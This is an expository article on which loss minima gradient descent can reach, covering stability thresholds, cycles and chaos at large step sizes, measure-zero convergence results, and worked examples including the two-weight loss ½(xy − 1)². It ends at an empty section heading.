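# Which minima gradient descent can reach: equal training loss, different stability

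## Gradient descent as a dynamical system

Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones on a set of examples. The training loss L(θ) is the network's average error over these examples when its weights are θ. The error on each example can be, for instance, half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Gradient descent starts with weights that are usually random and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

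A local minimum of the loss is a point where no nearby point has lower loss. It is a global minimum if no point anywhere has lower loss. Large networks tend to have many global minima, and *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) explains why by counting equations. A network with D weights and q outputs must satisfy qN equations to fit N examples exactly. If D is larger than qN, the solutions (when there are any) form a smooth set of dimension D − qN, apart from exceptional data sets. Every point in that set has zero loss, so the loss does not distinguish between them.

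Two minima with the same training loss can differ in how sharply the loss curves upward around them, and gradient descent with a fixed step size settles only at those where the curvature is low enough. This matters in practice because researchers have long associated flatter minima with better predictions on new data, although the link is heuristic.

### One step as a map

A single update sends the current weights θ to

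G(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss and η > 0 is the step size, also known as the learning rate. The function G is the gradient descent map, and training consists of applying it over and over to the starting weights θ₀. In mathematical terms this is a discrete dynamical system: a state, and a rule that turns each state into the next.

A fixed point of the map is a point with G(θ) = θ. Since η is not zero, this happens exactly where the gradient vanishes, so the fixed points are the critical points of the loss (minima, maxima and saddle points). Changing η does not move these points, but it changes how the iterates behave near them.

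The standard notion of stability goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) defines a fixed point θ* as Lyapunov stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that iterates starting within δ of θ* stay within ε of it at every later step. *Residual Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2018) defines both this and asymptotic stability, which also requires iterates from nearby starts to converge to θ*. If the loss is constant, for example, every point is a fixed point that is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

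### Where the threshold 2/η comes from

Take a loss of one variable, L(θ) = ½a(θ − θ*)², with curvature a > 0. Its derivative is a(θ − θ*). Writing e for the error θ − θ*, one update gives

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − ηa·eₖ = (1 − ηa)eₖ.

Each step multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − ηa, called the multiplier. The error shrinks to zero exactly when the multiplier is strictly between −1 and 1, which means a < 2/η.

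The sign of the multiplier also determines whether the iterates cross the minimum at each step. If ηa is below 1, they approach the minimum from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, they overshoot at every step but land closer each time. With a = 5 and η = 0.3, the multiplier is −0.5, and an initial error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. With η = 0.5, the multiplier is −1.5, and the errors grow without limit, starting with 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375. At η = 0.4, where ηa is exactly 2, the iterates alternate forever between two points at equal distances from the minimum.

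With many weights, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, takes the place of a. For the quadratic loss L(θ) = ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*) the error obeys

eₖ₊₁ = (I − ηH)eₖ.

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and each step multiplies the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. When all the eigenvalues are positive, gradient descent converges from every starting point if and only if ηλᵢ < 2 for each of them. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, imposes the tightest limit, so the sharpness must be below 2/η, the stability threshold. A single steep direction therefore limits the step size for all directions. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 100, the step size has to stay below 0.02, and the error along the gentle direction then shrinks by less than 2% per step.

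A smooth loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, so the linear approximation of G there is again I − ηH. A minimum is linearly stable if it is stable under this approximation. By Lyapunov's indirect method, the main tool in *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* (Nar and Sastry, 2018), a fixed point of G is asymptotically stable if all the multipliers are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and unstable if any is larger than 1. A minimum with positive curvature in every direction is therefore stable when its sharpness is below 2/η and unstable when it is above.

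For a quadratic loss, the Hessian is the same everywhere. Nar and Sastry use the example of ordinary least squares, where the model's output is linear in the weights and the Hessian depends only on the input data. All the minima therefore share one critical step size, even if there are infinitely many of them. When the loss is not quadratic, the Hessian varies from point to point, and each minimum has its own critical step size. This can happen with a single variable, as in Nar and Sastry's example of a function whose two minima require step sizes below 0.5 and 0.2. It happens in every network with more than one layer, because such a network multiplies weights together, which makes the squared error non-quadratic in the weights.

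### The descent lemma and the smoothness of the loss

The classical way to prove convergence does not look at fixed points at all. It bounds the loss from one step to the next. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, between any two points of the space. K is a smoothness constant of the loss. Under this assumption the loss never rises above a parabola of curvature K that touches it at the current point:

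L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + ½K‖θ′ − θ‖².

Putting the gradient descent update in place of θ′ gives the descent lemma:

L(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L(θₖ) − η(1 − ½Kη)‖∇L(θₖ)‖².

If η < 2/K, the factor in brackets is positive, so every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The usual training losses cannot fall below zero, so the total decrease is finite and the gradient tends to zero.

The condition η < 2/K resembles the stability threshold, but K is a bound for the whole space. For a twice differentiable loss, the smallest valid K is the largest absolute value of any Hessian eigenvalue anywhere in that space. No minimum can be sharper than that, so every minimum is stable when the step size is below 2/K. Stability can rule out some minima only when the step size is too large for the lemma in this form to apply.

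The smoothness constant for a small region around one minimum can be much lower than the constant for the whole space. As the region shrinks, its constant approaches the sharpness of that minimum, and this local value sets the step-size limit there. A finite constant for the whole space may not exist. Nar and Sastry prove that there is none for the loss of a deep linear network, whose output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input.

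*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses the function L(x) = ¼(x² − 1)² in detail. Its second derivative, 3x² − 1, grows without limit but equals 2 at both minima, x = 1 and x = −1. Both minima are stable for step sizes η < 1. The loss falls at every step, from all starts that do not diverge, only if η is at most 2(√2 − 1), about 0.83. Between 0.83 and 1, the iterates still converge but the loss can rise along the way, so the stability of a minimum does not guarantee steady descent.

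### From nearby starts to all starts

Stability describes how gradient descent behaves when it starts close to a minimum, but training rarely starts there. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, define two larger sets of starting points. The basin of attraction of a critical point contains every starting point from which the iterates converge to it. The convergence region is the union of the basins of all global minima.

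In Hofmann's example with η = 0.5, the convergence region lies between −√5 and √5, or about ±2.24. Outside it the iterates diverge. For example, a start at 3 goes to −9 and then to 351. Inside it, a start at 2 jumps over the nearer minimum at 1 and lands on the minimum at −1 after one step, so the two basins do not simply divide at zero.

Gradient flow, the continuous path dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) that gradient descent follows in the limit of vanishing step size, cannot do this. Starting from 2, the flow moves downhill to 1 and stops. The loss never rises along the flow, and every strict local minimum is stable, however sharp it is. The threshold 2/η arises only because gradient descent takes steps of finite length.

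From a start at √3 with η = 0.5, the first step goes exactly to 0, a local maximum, and the iterates stay there because the gradient is zero. Other starts reach 0 after two or three steps, but they are isolated points with zero total length. Such a set, like a curve in the plane, has measure zero, meaning that boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. Starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of falling into a given set of measure zero.

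Claims that gradient descent "cannot" converge to an unstable minimum exclude certain exceptional starting points. For the quadratic loss with eigenvalues 1 and 100, a step size of η = 0.05 gives multipliers of 0.95 and −4. Gradient descent then converges only from points exactly on the gentle axis, which is a line in the plane, because any error along the steep axis quadruples in size at each step.

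Extending this from the neighbourhood of a minimum to the whole space also requires G to be non-singular, meaning that the points it sends into any set of measure zero themselves form a set of measure zero. Otherwise a whole region could land on an exceptional line in one step. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives a loss for which this assumption can fail. The loss is θ² when |θ| > 2 and 0.5θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 otherwise. With η = 0.5, one step sends every start with |θ| > 2 to 0, which is a local maximum. With η = 0.25, one step halves each of these starts, so an interval of them maps to another interval instead of a single point.

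Earlier work had mostly assumed non-singularity or derived it from a finite smoothness constant and small steps. The 2025 paper proves it for networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and the common activation functions, including ReLU, for any data and any analytic loss function. The proof covers almost all step sizes, and examples like the one above show that it could not cover every step size. The result gives the measure-zero claims a rigorous basis for networks used in practice.

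### What the linear approximation leaves open

The linear test is inconclusive when the largest absolute value among the multipliers is exactly 1. This can happen at a minimum in two ways: the sharpness equals 2/η, which gives a multiplier of −1, or the curvature in some direction is zero, which gives a multiplier of 1.

*On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) compares gradient descent on ½x² + ¼x⁴ and ½x² − ¼x⁴. Both functions have a minimum at 0 with sharpness 1, so the sharpness equals the threshold 2/η when η = 2. At that step size, the update for the first function is x → −x − 2x³, and every step moves the iterate farther from 0. The update for the second is x → −x + 2x³, and iterates that start between −1 and 1 converge slowly to 0. At η = 2.1, iterates on the first function diverge, while those on the second end up alternating between about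 0.22 and −0.22.

The deciding quantities are the third and fourth derivatives at the minimum. In one variable, a stable two-point oscillation appears just above the threshold when

3(L‴)²/L″ > L⁗,

a condition that Chen and Bruna found in 2023. Lopsidedness of the valley helps, and walls that steepen equally on both sides hurt. Mulayoff and Stich derived the exact version for many variables, in which the left side becomes a sum over all eigenvectors of the Hessian. Their theorem assumes positive curvature in every direction, which large networks without explicit regularisation usually lack.

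Zero curvature is normal when the minima form a connected set. Every point on the set is a fixed point of gradient descent, so the multiplier in directions along the set is 1 for every step size. No such minimum can be asymptotically stable, because gradient descent started at a neighbouring minimum stays there. Chemnitz and colleagues therefore separate the directions along the set from those across it. Instead of convergence to θ* itself, they require only that, for any neighbourhood of θ*, gradient descent converges to some minimum in that neighbourhood from a set of starting points with positive volume. When the curvature is positive in every direction across the set, this requirement is met if the sharpness is below the usual threshold of 2/η and fails if it is above.

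In the linear approximation the iterates don't move along the set of minima, but in the full dynamics they drift. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, calculates this drift for iterates that bounce across the valley in the direction of greatest curvature, at distance p from a minimum. Every two steps, they shift toward flatter minima by about ηp² times the slope of the sharpness along the set. Gan also proves that gradient descent converges to some point of the set from every starting point near a minimum with sharpness exactly 2/η. The proof requires a single largest eigenvalue, positive curvature across the set, a condition on the higher derivatives like the one above, and a sharpness that changes along the set at that minimum.

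MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, describe gradient descent near the flattest minima of a least-squares problem with more weights than equations. They make further geometric assumptions, which they verify for products of matrices. Let λ* be the sharpness of these minima. For a step size η just below 2/λ*, the iterates converge exponentially fast, generally to a minimum that is not quite the flattest. At η = 2/λ*, they converge to a flattest minimum, but only at a polynomial rate. For η slightly larger, every minimum in the neighbourhood is too sharp to be stable, and the iterates settle into an oscillation between two points on either side of the set of minima.

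## A function of one variable with two minima

The polynomial

f(x) = (x² + 1)(x − 1)²(x − 2)²

is zero at x = 1 and x = 2 and positive everywhere else, so it has two global minima with the same value. It is the function from Nar and Sastry whose two minima require different step sizes.

Near x = 1, the product of the factors other than (x − 1)² is close to (1 + 1)(1 − 2)² = 2, so the function is approximately 2(x − 1)² and its second derivative at the minimum is 4. Near x = 2, the product of the remaining factors is close to (4 + 1)(2 − 1)² = 5, and the second derivative is 10. A minimum is stable when the second derivative there is below 2/η, so the minimum at 1 is stable for η < 0.5 and the one at 2 only for η < 0.2. For η between 0.2 and 0.5, only the minimum at 1 is stable.

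Take η = 0.3. The multiplier is 1 − 0.3 · 4 = −0.2 at the first minimum and 1 − 0.3 · 10 = −2 at the second. The derivative is

f′(x) = 2(x − 1)(x − 2)(3x³ − 6x² + 4x − 3),

and gradient descent from two starts, each 0.01 above a minimum, gives the following iterates.

| Step | Start near 1 | Start near 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0100 | 2.0100 |
| 1 | 0.9982 | 1.9787 |
| 2 | 1.0004 | 2.0370 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 1.9079 |
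| 4 | 1.0000 | 2.0898 |
| 5 | 1.0000 | 1.7060 |
| 6 | 1.0000 | 1.8625 |

Near 1, the error changes sign and shrinks to about a fifth at each step. Near 2, it roughly doubles at first, as expected from the multiplier. The linear approximation then breaks down, but the iterates don't diverge or move to the stable minimum. A local maximum at about x = 1.556 separates the two minima. At η = 0.3, gradient descent maps the interval from 1.705 to 2.09 into itself, so iterates that enter it never leave. Iterates that start between the maximum and 1.705 move right until they enter it too.

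Nar and Sastry state that if gradient descent with step size η = 0.3 converges from a randomly chosen start, the limit is almost surely (with probability 1) x = 1. This is correct, but it applies only when gradient descent converges, and almost all starts between 1.556 and 2.09 converge to neither minimum. Making the sharper minimum unstable therefore does not by itself send the iterates to the flatter one. At η = 0.35, the iterates are no longer confined to the right of the hill. They can reach about 2.12, and from there a single step takes them to about 1.45, on the other side of the hilltop, after which they converge to 1.

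### Cycles around an unstable minimum

For step sizes slightly above 0.2, the motion around x = 2 is regular. At η = 0.21, nearby iterates end up alternating between about 1.953 and 2.033, where the loss is about 0.010 and 0.006. This is a cycle of period two, meaning that two steps of gradient descent bring each point back to itself.

Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, proved that such cycles exist for step sizes slightly above 2/f″ under the condition on the third and fourth derivatives given earlier. The condition holds at x = 2, where the second, third and fourth derivatives are 10, 84 and 336, since 3 · 84²/10 is about 2,117, well above 336. The existence of a cycle does not guarantee that iterates converge to it. For the function ¼(x² − μ)² with μ > 0, Chen and Bruna proved that they do, for step sizes somewhat above the threshold,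 from all the starts they consider except a set of measure zero.

With μ = 1 this is the function that Hofmann analyses, with minima at 1 and −1 that are stable for η < 1. He traces what happens as η increases further. Just above 1, a cycle appears around each minimum. The cycle around x = 1 consists of the two points

x± = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)).

At η = 1.1, the iterates alternate between about 0.815 and 1.116. The curvature of the loss is 0.99 at the first point and 2.74 at the second, while the threshold 2/η is 1.82. Hofmann proves that the two points always lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so one is flat enough for the step size and the other is too sharp.

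The multiplier of a cycle is the product of the multipliers at its points. For the cycle of two, it equals 9 − 2(1 + η)², which stays between −1 and 1 until η reaches √5 − 1, about 1.236. The cycle then becomes unstable and gives way to a cycle of four, followed by eight, sixteen and so on. These doublings come ever closer together and accumulate at η ≈ 1.302. For larger step sizes the motion is chaotic, apart from windows in which a stable cycle reappears. The iterates stay on one side of zero until η is about 1.598, when crossings between the two valleys become possible. The interval from −√2 to √2 still maps into itself at η = 2, but not above 2, where iterates can escape to infinity. For step sizes between 1 and 2, gradient descent therefore need not converge to a minimum or diverge.

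In another of Nar and Sastry's examples, no step size is small enough. The function (2/3)|x|^(3/2) is convex, with a single minimum at 0. Its second derivative, 1/(2√|x|), grows without limit as x approaches 0, so the minimum is effectively infinitely sharp. For positive x, the update is

x → x − η√x,

and for negative x it is the mirror image. The point η²/4 goes to η²/4 − η · η/2 = −η²/4 and then back again.

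Almost every start ends in this cycle, and the reason is elementary. Measure the distance from 0 in units of η², and call it v. One step changes v to |v − √v|. If v is greater than 1, it falls until it is at most 1. If v is strictly between 0 and 1, the next value is √v − v, which is at most ¼. From there v rises towards ¼ without passing it. With η = 1, a start at 0.01 leads to −0.09, 0.21, −0.2483 and 0.249997. The only way to reach the minimum is to land on v = 1 exactly, since the next step then gives 0. The starts that do so, together with 0 itself, are

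0, ±η², ±((3 + √5)/2)η², …

They form a countable set (its members can be listed one after another), so their total length is zero. The loss is η³/12 at both points of the cycle, so a plot of the training loss against time would level off as if the weights had settled. Nar and Sastry conclude that a training loss that has stopped changing at a value above the minimum does not imply that training is stuck at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The weights may still be moving. Halving the step size η divides the distance between the two points by four.

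### When the start decides

The minimum of xⁿ at 0, where n is an even number greater than 2, is the opposite case. Its curvature is zero, which leaves the linear test inconclusive at every step size. Nar and Sastry's third example settles the matter directly. The update is

x → x(1 − ηn·xⁿ⁻²).

If |x|ⁿ⁻² < 2/(ηn), the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the next iterate is closer to 0 and satisfies the same condition. The iterates therefore converge to 0. If |x|ⁿ⁻² > 2/(ηn), the factor is below −1 and the iterates diverge.

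For x⁴ with η = 0.1, gradient descent converges only from starts within √5, about 2.236, of the minimum at 0. A start at 2 goes to −1.2, −0.509 and −0.456, while a start at 2.5 goes to −3.75 and then 17.3. Convergence slows near the minimum, where the slope almost vanishes, and after 1,000 steps the distance is still about 0.035. A smaller step size widens the range, so any start converges if the step size is small enough. This function is convex too, and it shows that a minimum can be stable at every step size even though, at any fixed step size, gradient descent fails to reach it from distant starts.

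### From unstable to almost never reached

An unstable minimum repels nearby iterates, but this alone does not rule out convergence from starts elsewhere. Near x = 2 with η = 0.3, each step roughly doubles the distance from 2, so the iterates converge to 2 only if one of them lands on it exactly. The real points that G maps to 2 are 2 itself and about 0.273 and 1.788, and each of these has its own predecessors. Because G is a polynomial of degree five, no point has more than five predecessors, so only countably many starts ever reach 2.

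With many weights, iterates can approach an unstable minimum gradually, as they did along the gentle axis of the quadratic loss with eigenvalues 1 and 100. The stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems restricts where this can happen. If at least one multiplier at a fixed point is greater than 1 in absolute value, the point has a neighbourhood B such that any iterates that stay in B forever lie on a surface W. This surface has fewer dimensions than the whole space, so it has measure zero.

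Iterates that start far away and converge to the fixed point must eventually enter B and stay there. From then on they lie on W, so the starting point is in the preimage of W under t steps of G, for some t. If G is non-singular, meaning that preimages of measure-zero sets have measure zero, then each of these preimages has measure zero, and so does their union over all t.

When the unstable minima form a curve or a larger connected set, applying the theorem to each one separately is not enough, because there are uncountably many of them and a union of uncountably many measure-zero sets can fill a region. But countably many of the neighbourhoods B can cover all the unstable minima, and the theorem applies to any iterates that stay in one neighbourhood, whichever point they converge to. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) introduced this covering argument for saddle points, extending a result by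 Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht for isolated saddle points. Both results assume a step size below 1/K, where K is the smoothness constant. At these step sizes, G has a smooth inverse and is therefore non-singular, but every minimum is stable, so the theorem cannot exclude any of them.

Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, applied the argument to minima that are too sharp. If every critical point in a region has either a negative Hessian eigenvalue or sharpness above 2/η, gradient descent converges to none of them, except from a set of starting points of measure zero. One eigenvalue above 2/η is enough, even if gradient descent contracts along every other direction. The theorem assumes that G is non-singular and that 1/η is not an eigenvalue of the Hessian at any critical point.

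Ahn and colleagues did not check the first assumption for particular models, but Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved it for deep linear networks with squared error in a 2024 paper. The map G can collapse a region only where the determinant of I − ηH is zero. For a linear network, this determinant is a polynomial in the weights that is not zero everywhere, so its zeros have measure zero. They proved the same for analytic losses, which have a convergent power series around each point, when the Hessian eigenvalues are not constant. If some positive eigenvalue also stays above a fixed bound at all the global minima, there is a critical step size above which almost no starting point converges to any of them. The critical step size for Nar and Sastry's polynomial is 0.5.

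Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, removed both assumptions for any loss with continuous second derivatives, but their result excludes a measure-zero set of step sizes. At each point, the determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so only finitely many step sizes make it zero. Exchanging the order of integration then shows that for almost every η, the determinant is zero only on a set of points of measure zero. Their proof also uses a version of the stable manifold theorem that does not require G to be invertible near the fixed point. Musat and Boumal's result covers every unstable fixed point, whether a saddle or a sharp minimum. It does not cover losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, which require the later non-singularity proof by Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar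 point out that repeated applications of a non-singular map are again non-singular, which allows the same kind of stability analysis for cycles.

### When a whole interval lands on the minimum

In the earlier example of a singular map, a whole region landed on a local maximum in one step. The same can happen at a sharp minimum, even if the function is smooth. All it takes is an interval where f′(x) = x/η, because x − η · x/η = 0. Choose a function with

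f′(x) = 3x/η for |x| ≤ 1, and f′(x) = x/η for |x| ≥ 2,

and let the factor in front of x fall smoothly from 3/η to 1/η in between. The slope is positive to the right of 0 and negative to the left, so 0 is the only minimum. Its sharpness is 3/η, well above the threshold, and nearby errors double at every step. Yet every start with |x| ≥ 2 reaches 0 in one step and stays there.

The instability does not affect these starts because they land exactly on the minimum without first passing near it. A slightly different step size would make them miss. With a step size 1% larger, a start at 3 lands at −0.03 instead of 0, and the errors then grow again.

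In more dimensions, iterates can converge to a saddle without landing exactly on it. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (Schaeffer and McCalla, 2019) constructs a smooth function of x and y with a saddle at the origin. With η = ½, one step sends every start with y ≥ 30 to the line x = 0, where each further step reduces y by a quarter, so the iterates converge to the saddle. The first step thus maps a region of positive area into the measure-zero set of points from which iterates converge to the saddle. Non-singularity therefore has to hold for all measure-zero sets, because excluding only the starts that land exactly on the fixed point would not prevent this.

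### Small steps and sharp minima

The results so far rule out minima for which the step size is too large. Josz and Ouyang (2025) prove a converse for small steps in *Reachability of gradient dynamics*. It applies to tame functions, a class that includes all polynomials and excludes endless oscillations such as those of sin(1/x) near 0. Suppose such a function has a finite smoothness constant K and the step size is below 1/K. Then, arbitrarily close to every local minimum that is not also a local maximum, there is a starting point other than the minimum itself from which gradient descent converges to that minimum.

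The proof runs gradient descent backwards, which is possible for step sizes below 1/K because every point then has a predecessor. Josz and Ouyang take a sequence of points that approach the chosen minimum, trace each one back until it is a certain distance away, and show that these distant points have a limit from which gradient descent converges to that minimum.

The theorem adds little for a minimum with positive curvature, because the linear test already gives a whole neighbourhood of starts that converge to it. With η = 0.1, the multipliers for Nar and Sastry's polynomial are 0.6 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2, so both minima attract nearby starts. The theorem is more useful for minima with zero curvature in some direction, where the linear test is inconclusive. But it guarantees only one start that converges, and the set of all such starts may have measure zero. The theorem also applies to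 saddle points. On ½x² − ½y², gradient descent with a small step converges to the saddle at the origin from every start on the x-axis and from no others. Small steps make it possible to reach sharp minima, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of reaching them.

The finite smoothness constant also matters. The function x² sin² x has a global minimum at every multiple of π, and the curvature at nπ is 2n²π². Each minimum is stable if the step size is small enough, but no step size makes all of them stable. At η = 0.01, where the curvature threshold for stability is 200, only the minima at 0, ±π, ±2π and ±3π are stable.

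## Two weights whose product must equal a target

The smallest network with more than one layer has two weights, x and y, and multiplies its input by both. If the only training example is the input 1 with the correct answer 1, the loss is

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)².

Its global minima form the hyperbola xy = 1. On each branch, no hill separates the sharp minima from the flat ones. The one-variable functions above had isolated minima, so iterates that left an unstable minimum had to cross a hill to reach a flatter one.

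The Hessian of this loss has y² and x² on the diagonal and 2xy − 1 off the diagonal. At a minimum the off-diagonal entries are 1, so the determinant x²y² − 1 is zero, and one eigenvalue is therefore zero, in the direction along the hyperbola. The other eigenvalue is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the sharpness of a minimum is x² + y². The sharpness is lowest at the balanced minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the two weights are equal and it is 2. It grows without limit as one weight gets larger and the other smaller. At (10, 0.1), for example, it is 100.01, although the network computes the same function there as at (1, 1). The only other critical point is a saddle at the origin.

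A minimum is unstable if x² + y² is greater than 2/η. For η = 0.4 the threshold is 5, so the stable minima with positive weights have x between about 0.457 and 2.189. As η increases, this stretch of minima shrinks towards (1, 1). Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use this loss to illustrate their theorem on critical step sizes. The critical step size here is 1, because no minimum is stable for η > 1.

### Why oscillation leads to flatter minima

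Write e for the error xy − 1. One update replaces x by x − ηey and y by y − ηex. Adding and subtracting these two expressions, as Liang and Montúfar do, gives

x + y → (1 − ηe)(x + y),
x − y → (1 + ηe)(x − y).

The product of the two lines is an exact rule for the imbalance x² − y²:

x² − y² → (1 − η²e²)(x² − y²).

Gradient flow leaves the imbalance unchanged. Gradient descent with a very small step size η almost preserves it, because each step changes the imbalance by a fraction proportional to η², while the number of steps grows only like 1/η.

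The imbalance also determines where gradient flow ends. For any two numbers,

(x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4(xy)².

At a minimum xy is 1, so a flow that starts with imbalance D ends at a minimum with sharpness √(D² + 4). A gradient descent step that brings D closer to zero therefore moves the weights onto a flow path that ends at a flatter minimum. A step brings D closer to zero whenever the weights are unbalanced and 0 < η|e| < √2.

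The rule contains the square of the error, so the imbalance changes in the same direction whether the product is too high or too low. These changes add up as the iterates bounce from one side of the hyperbola to the other. Near a stable minimum, the error soon dies out and the imbalance hardly changes. If the minimum is unstable, the error grows, and the imbalance keeps falling until the nearby minima are flat enough for the oscillation to shrink. For a small oscillation at distance p from a minimum with sharpness 2/η, two steps reduce the imbalance by a fraction of about 4ηp². This agrees with the drift that Gan calculated for general losses.

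A step increases the size of the imbalance when η|e| is greater than √2. With η = 0.4 and a start at (2.3, −1.5), the error is −4.45, and the first step changes the imbalance from 3.04 to −6.59. Later steps reduce its size, and the weights end close to balance, at a minimum with sharpness of about 2.03.

In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) study the same quantity for products of several weights. This quantity is the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. They prove that no step of gradient descent increases it if the start satisfies certain conditions. These include that the product of the weights must stay positive and that the quantity must start at no more than √2 times the stability threshold.

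### A run from (3, 0.5)

At the point (3, 0.5) the product is 1.5, the loss is 0.125 and the imbalance is 8.75. Gradient flow from there ends near (2.98, 0.34), a minimum with sharpness of about 8.98. This minimum is stable only for step sizes below about 0.223. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 produces the following iterates. The last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from each one.

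| Step | x | y | Error e | Loss | x² − y² | Sharpness at end of flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 8.75 | 8.98 |
| 1 | 2.900 | −0.100 | −1.290 | 0.832 | 8.40 | 8.63 |
| 2 | 2.848 | 1.396 | 2.978 | 4.433 | 6.16 | 6.48 |
| 3 | 1.185 | −1.996 | −3.366 | 5.665 | −2.58 | 3.26 |
| 4 | −1.502 | −0.400 | −0.399 | 0.080 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| 5 | −1.566 | −0.640 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 2.04 | 2.86 |

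The loss rises for three steps, to about 45 times its initial value, then falls sharply. The weights settle near (−1.57, −0.64), where the sharpness is about 2.86. The last column, which gives the sharpness at the end of the flow, falls at every step. It drops below the threshold of 5 at step 3, and the loss falls from step 4 on. The conditions of Kreisler and colleagues do not cover this run, because the product of the weights becomes negative at step 1. The sharpness at the end of the flow still falls throughout because η|e| never exceeds 1.35.

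The update of the error explains the rise and the collapse:

e → e(1 − η(x² + y²) + η²e(1 + e)).

At the start, η(x² + y²) is 3.7 and the last term is only 0.12, so the first step multiplies the error by −2.58. By step 3, x² + y² has fallen to 5.39 and the last term has grown to 1.27, so the multiplier is about 0.12. At the next step it is almost zero.

Both weights end up negative because x + y and x − y each changed sign once. The sum changed sign at a step where 1 − ηe was negative, and the difference at another step where 1 + ηe was negative. Moving to the other branch of the hyperbola doesn't change the network's output, which depends only on the product.

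Other step sizes from the same start give less violent runs.

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Highest loss | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.125 | 8.8 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.46 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

With η = 0.2 the loss falls at every step, and the weights end close to the minimum that gradient flow selects. At the larger step sizes that minimum is unstable, and gradient descent ends at a much flatter minimum than stability requires. At η = 0.3, for example, a sharpness of 6.6 would have been low enough, but the final sharpness is 3.2. Kreisler and colleagues point out that the sharpness in two-layer factorisation problems drops quickly below 2/η, rather than hovering near that value for a long time as it does at the edge of stability in larger networks and in products of more weights.

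### The largest step size that works from a given start

The stability threshold limits where gradient descent can end, but it does not tell whether a particular start leads there. For this loss Liang and Montúfar found the exact answer. Let S be the starting value of x² + y² and e the starting error. The critical step size is

η* = min{1, 8/(S + √(S² − 16e))}.

For almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if η < η* and to no minimum if η > η*. For the start (3, 0.5), S is 9.25 and e is 0.5, which gives η* ≈ 0.443. At η = 0.45, just above this value, the loss drops to about 0.02 at step 3, but then it grows without limit and exceeds 3,000 by step 8.

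For a fixed step size below 1, the same result describes the convergence region. Up to a set of measure zero, it consists of the points with

η(x² + y²) − η²(xy − 1) < 4.

This is the inside of an ellipse centred at the origin, with its long axis along the line x = y. At η = 0.4, it extends 3.46 from the origin along that line and 2.83 at right angles to it. On the hyperbola the error is zero, so the condition becomes x² + y² < 4/η, and this bound is twice the stability threshold. Minima with sharpness between 2/η and 4/η therefore repel gradient descent, but the iterates reach a flatter minimum from almost every start close enough to one of them. The iterates diverge from almost every start close enough to a minimum with sharpness above 4/η.

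A short calculation explains why the ellipse is the boundary. Let B be the left side of the inequality minus 4, so that B is negative inside the ellipse and positive outside. Inserting the update for x and y gives

B → B(1 + η²e(1 + e)).

The product e(1 + e) is never below −¼, so for η < 2 the factor in brackets is always positive. B therefore never changes sign, which means that iterates cannot cross the ellipse in either direction, and those that start inside it cannot diverge.

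To prove convergence inside, Liang and Montúfar track the quantity

Q = x² + y² + √((x² + y²)² − 16e).

The ellipse is the set where Q = 8/η. A step never increases Q from a point inside the ellipse and never decreases it from a point outside. In the run with η = 0.4, where 8/η is 20, Q goes from 18.06 to 17.99, 17.39, 14.49, 5.91 and 5.72. Q falls even at step 2, where the loss and x² + y² both rise. At a minimum, Q is twice the sharpness.

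The exceptions inside the ellipse include starting points on the line x = −y, from which gradient descent converges to the saddle at the origin. Outside the ellipse, the iterates diverge unless one of them lands exactly on a minimum. Close to the boundary, the final sharpness can take any value between 2 and 2/η, so the ordering in the table of step sizes does not hold there.

The formula also covers vectors x and y with any number of entries if xy stands for their inner product and x² + y² for the sum of their squared lengths. The updates of x + y and x − y keep the same form, so each of these vectors stays on its original line through the origin. For a target other than 1, the step size limit changes from 1 to 1 divided by the target's absolute value, and the second expression changes accordingly.

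### The earlier guarantee

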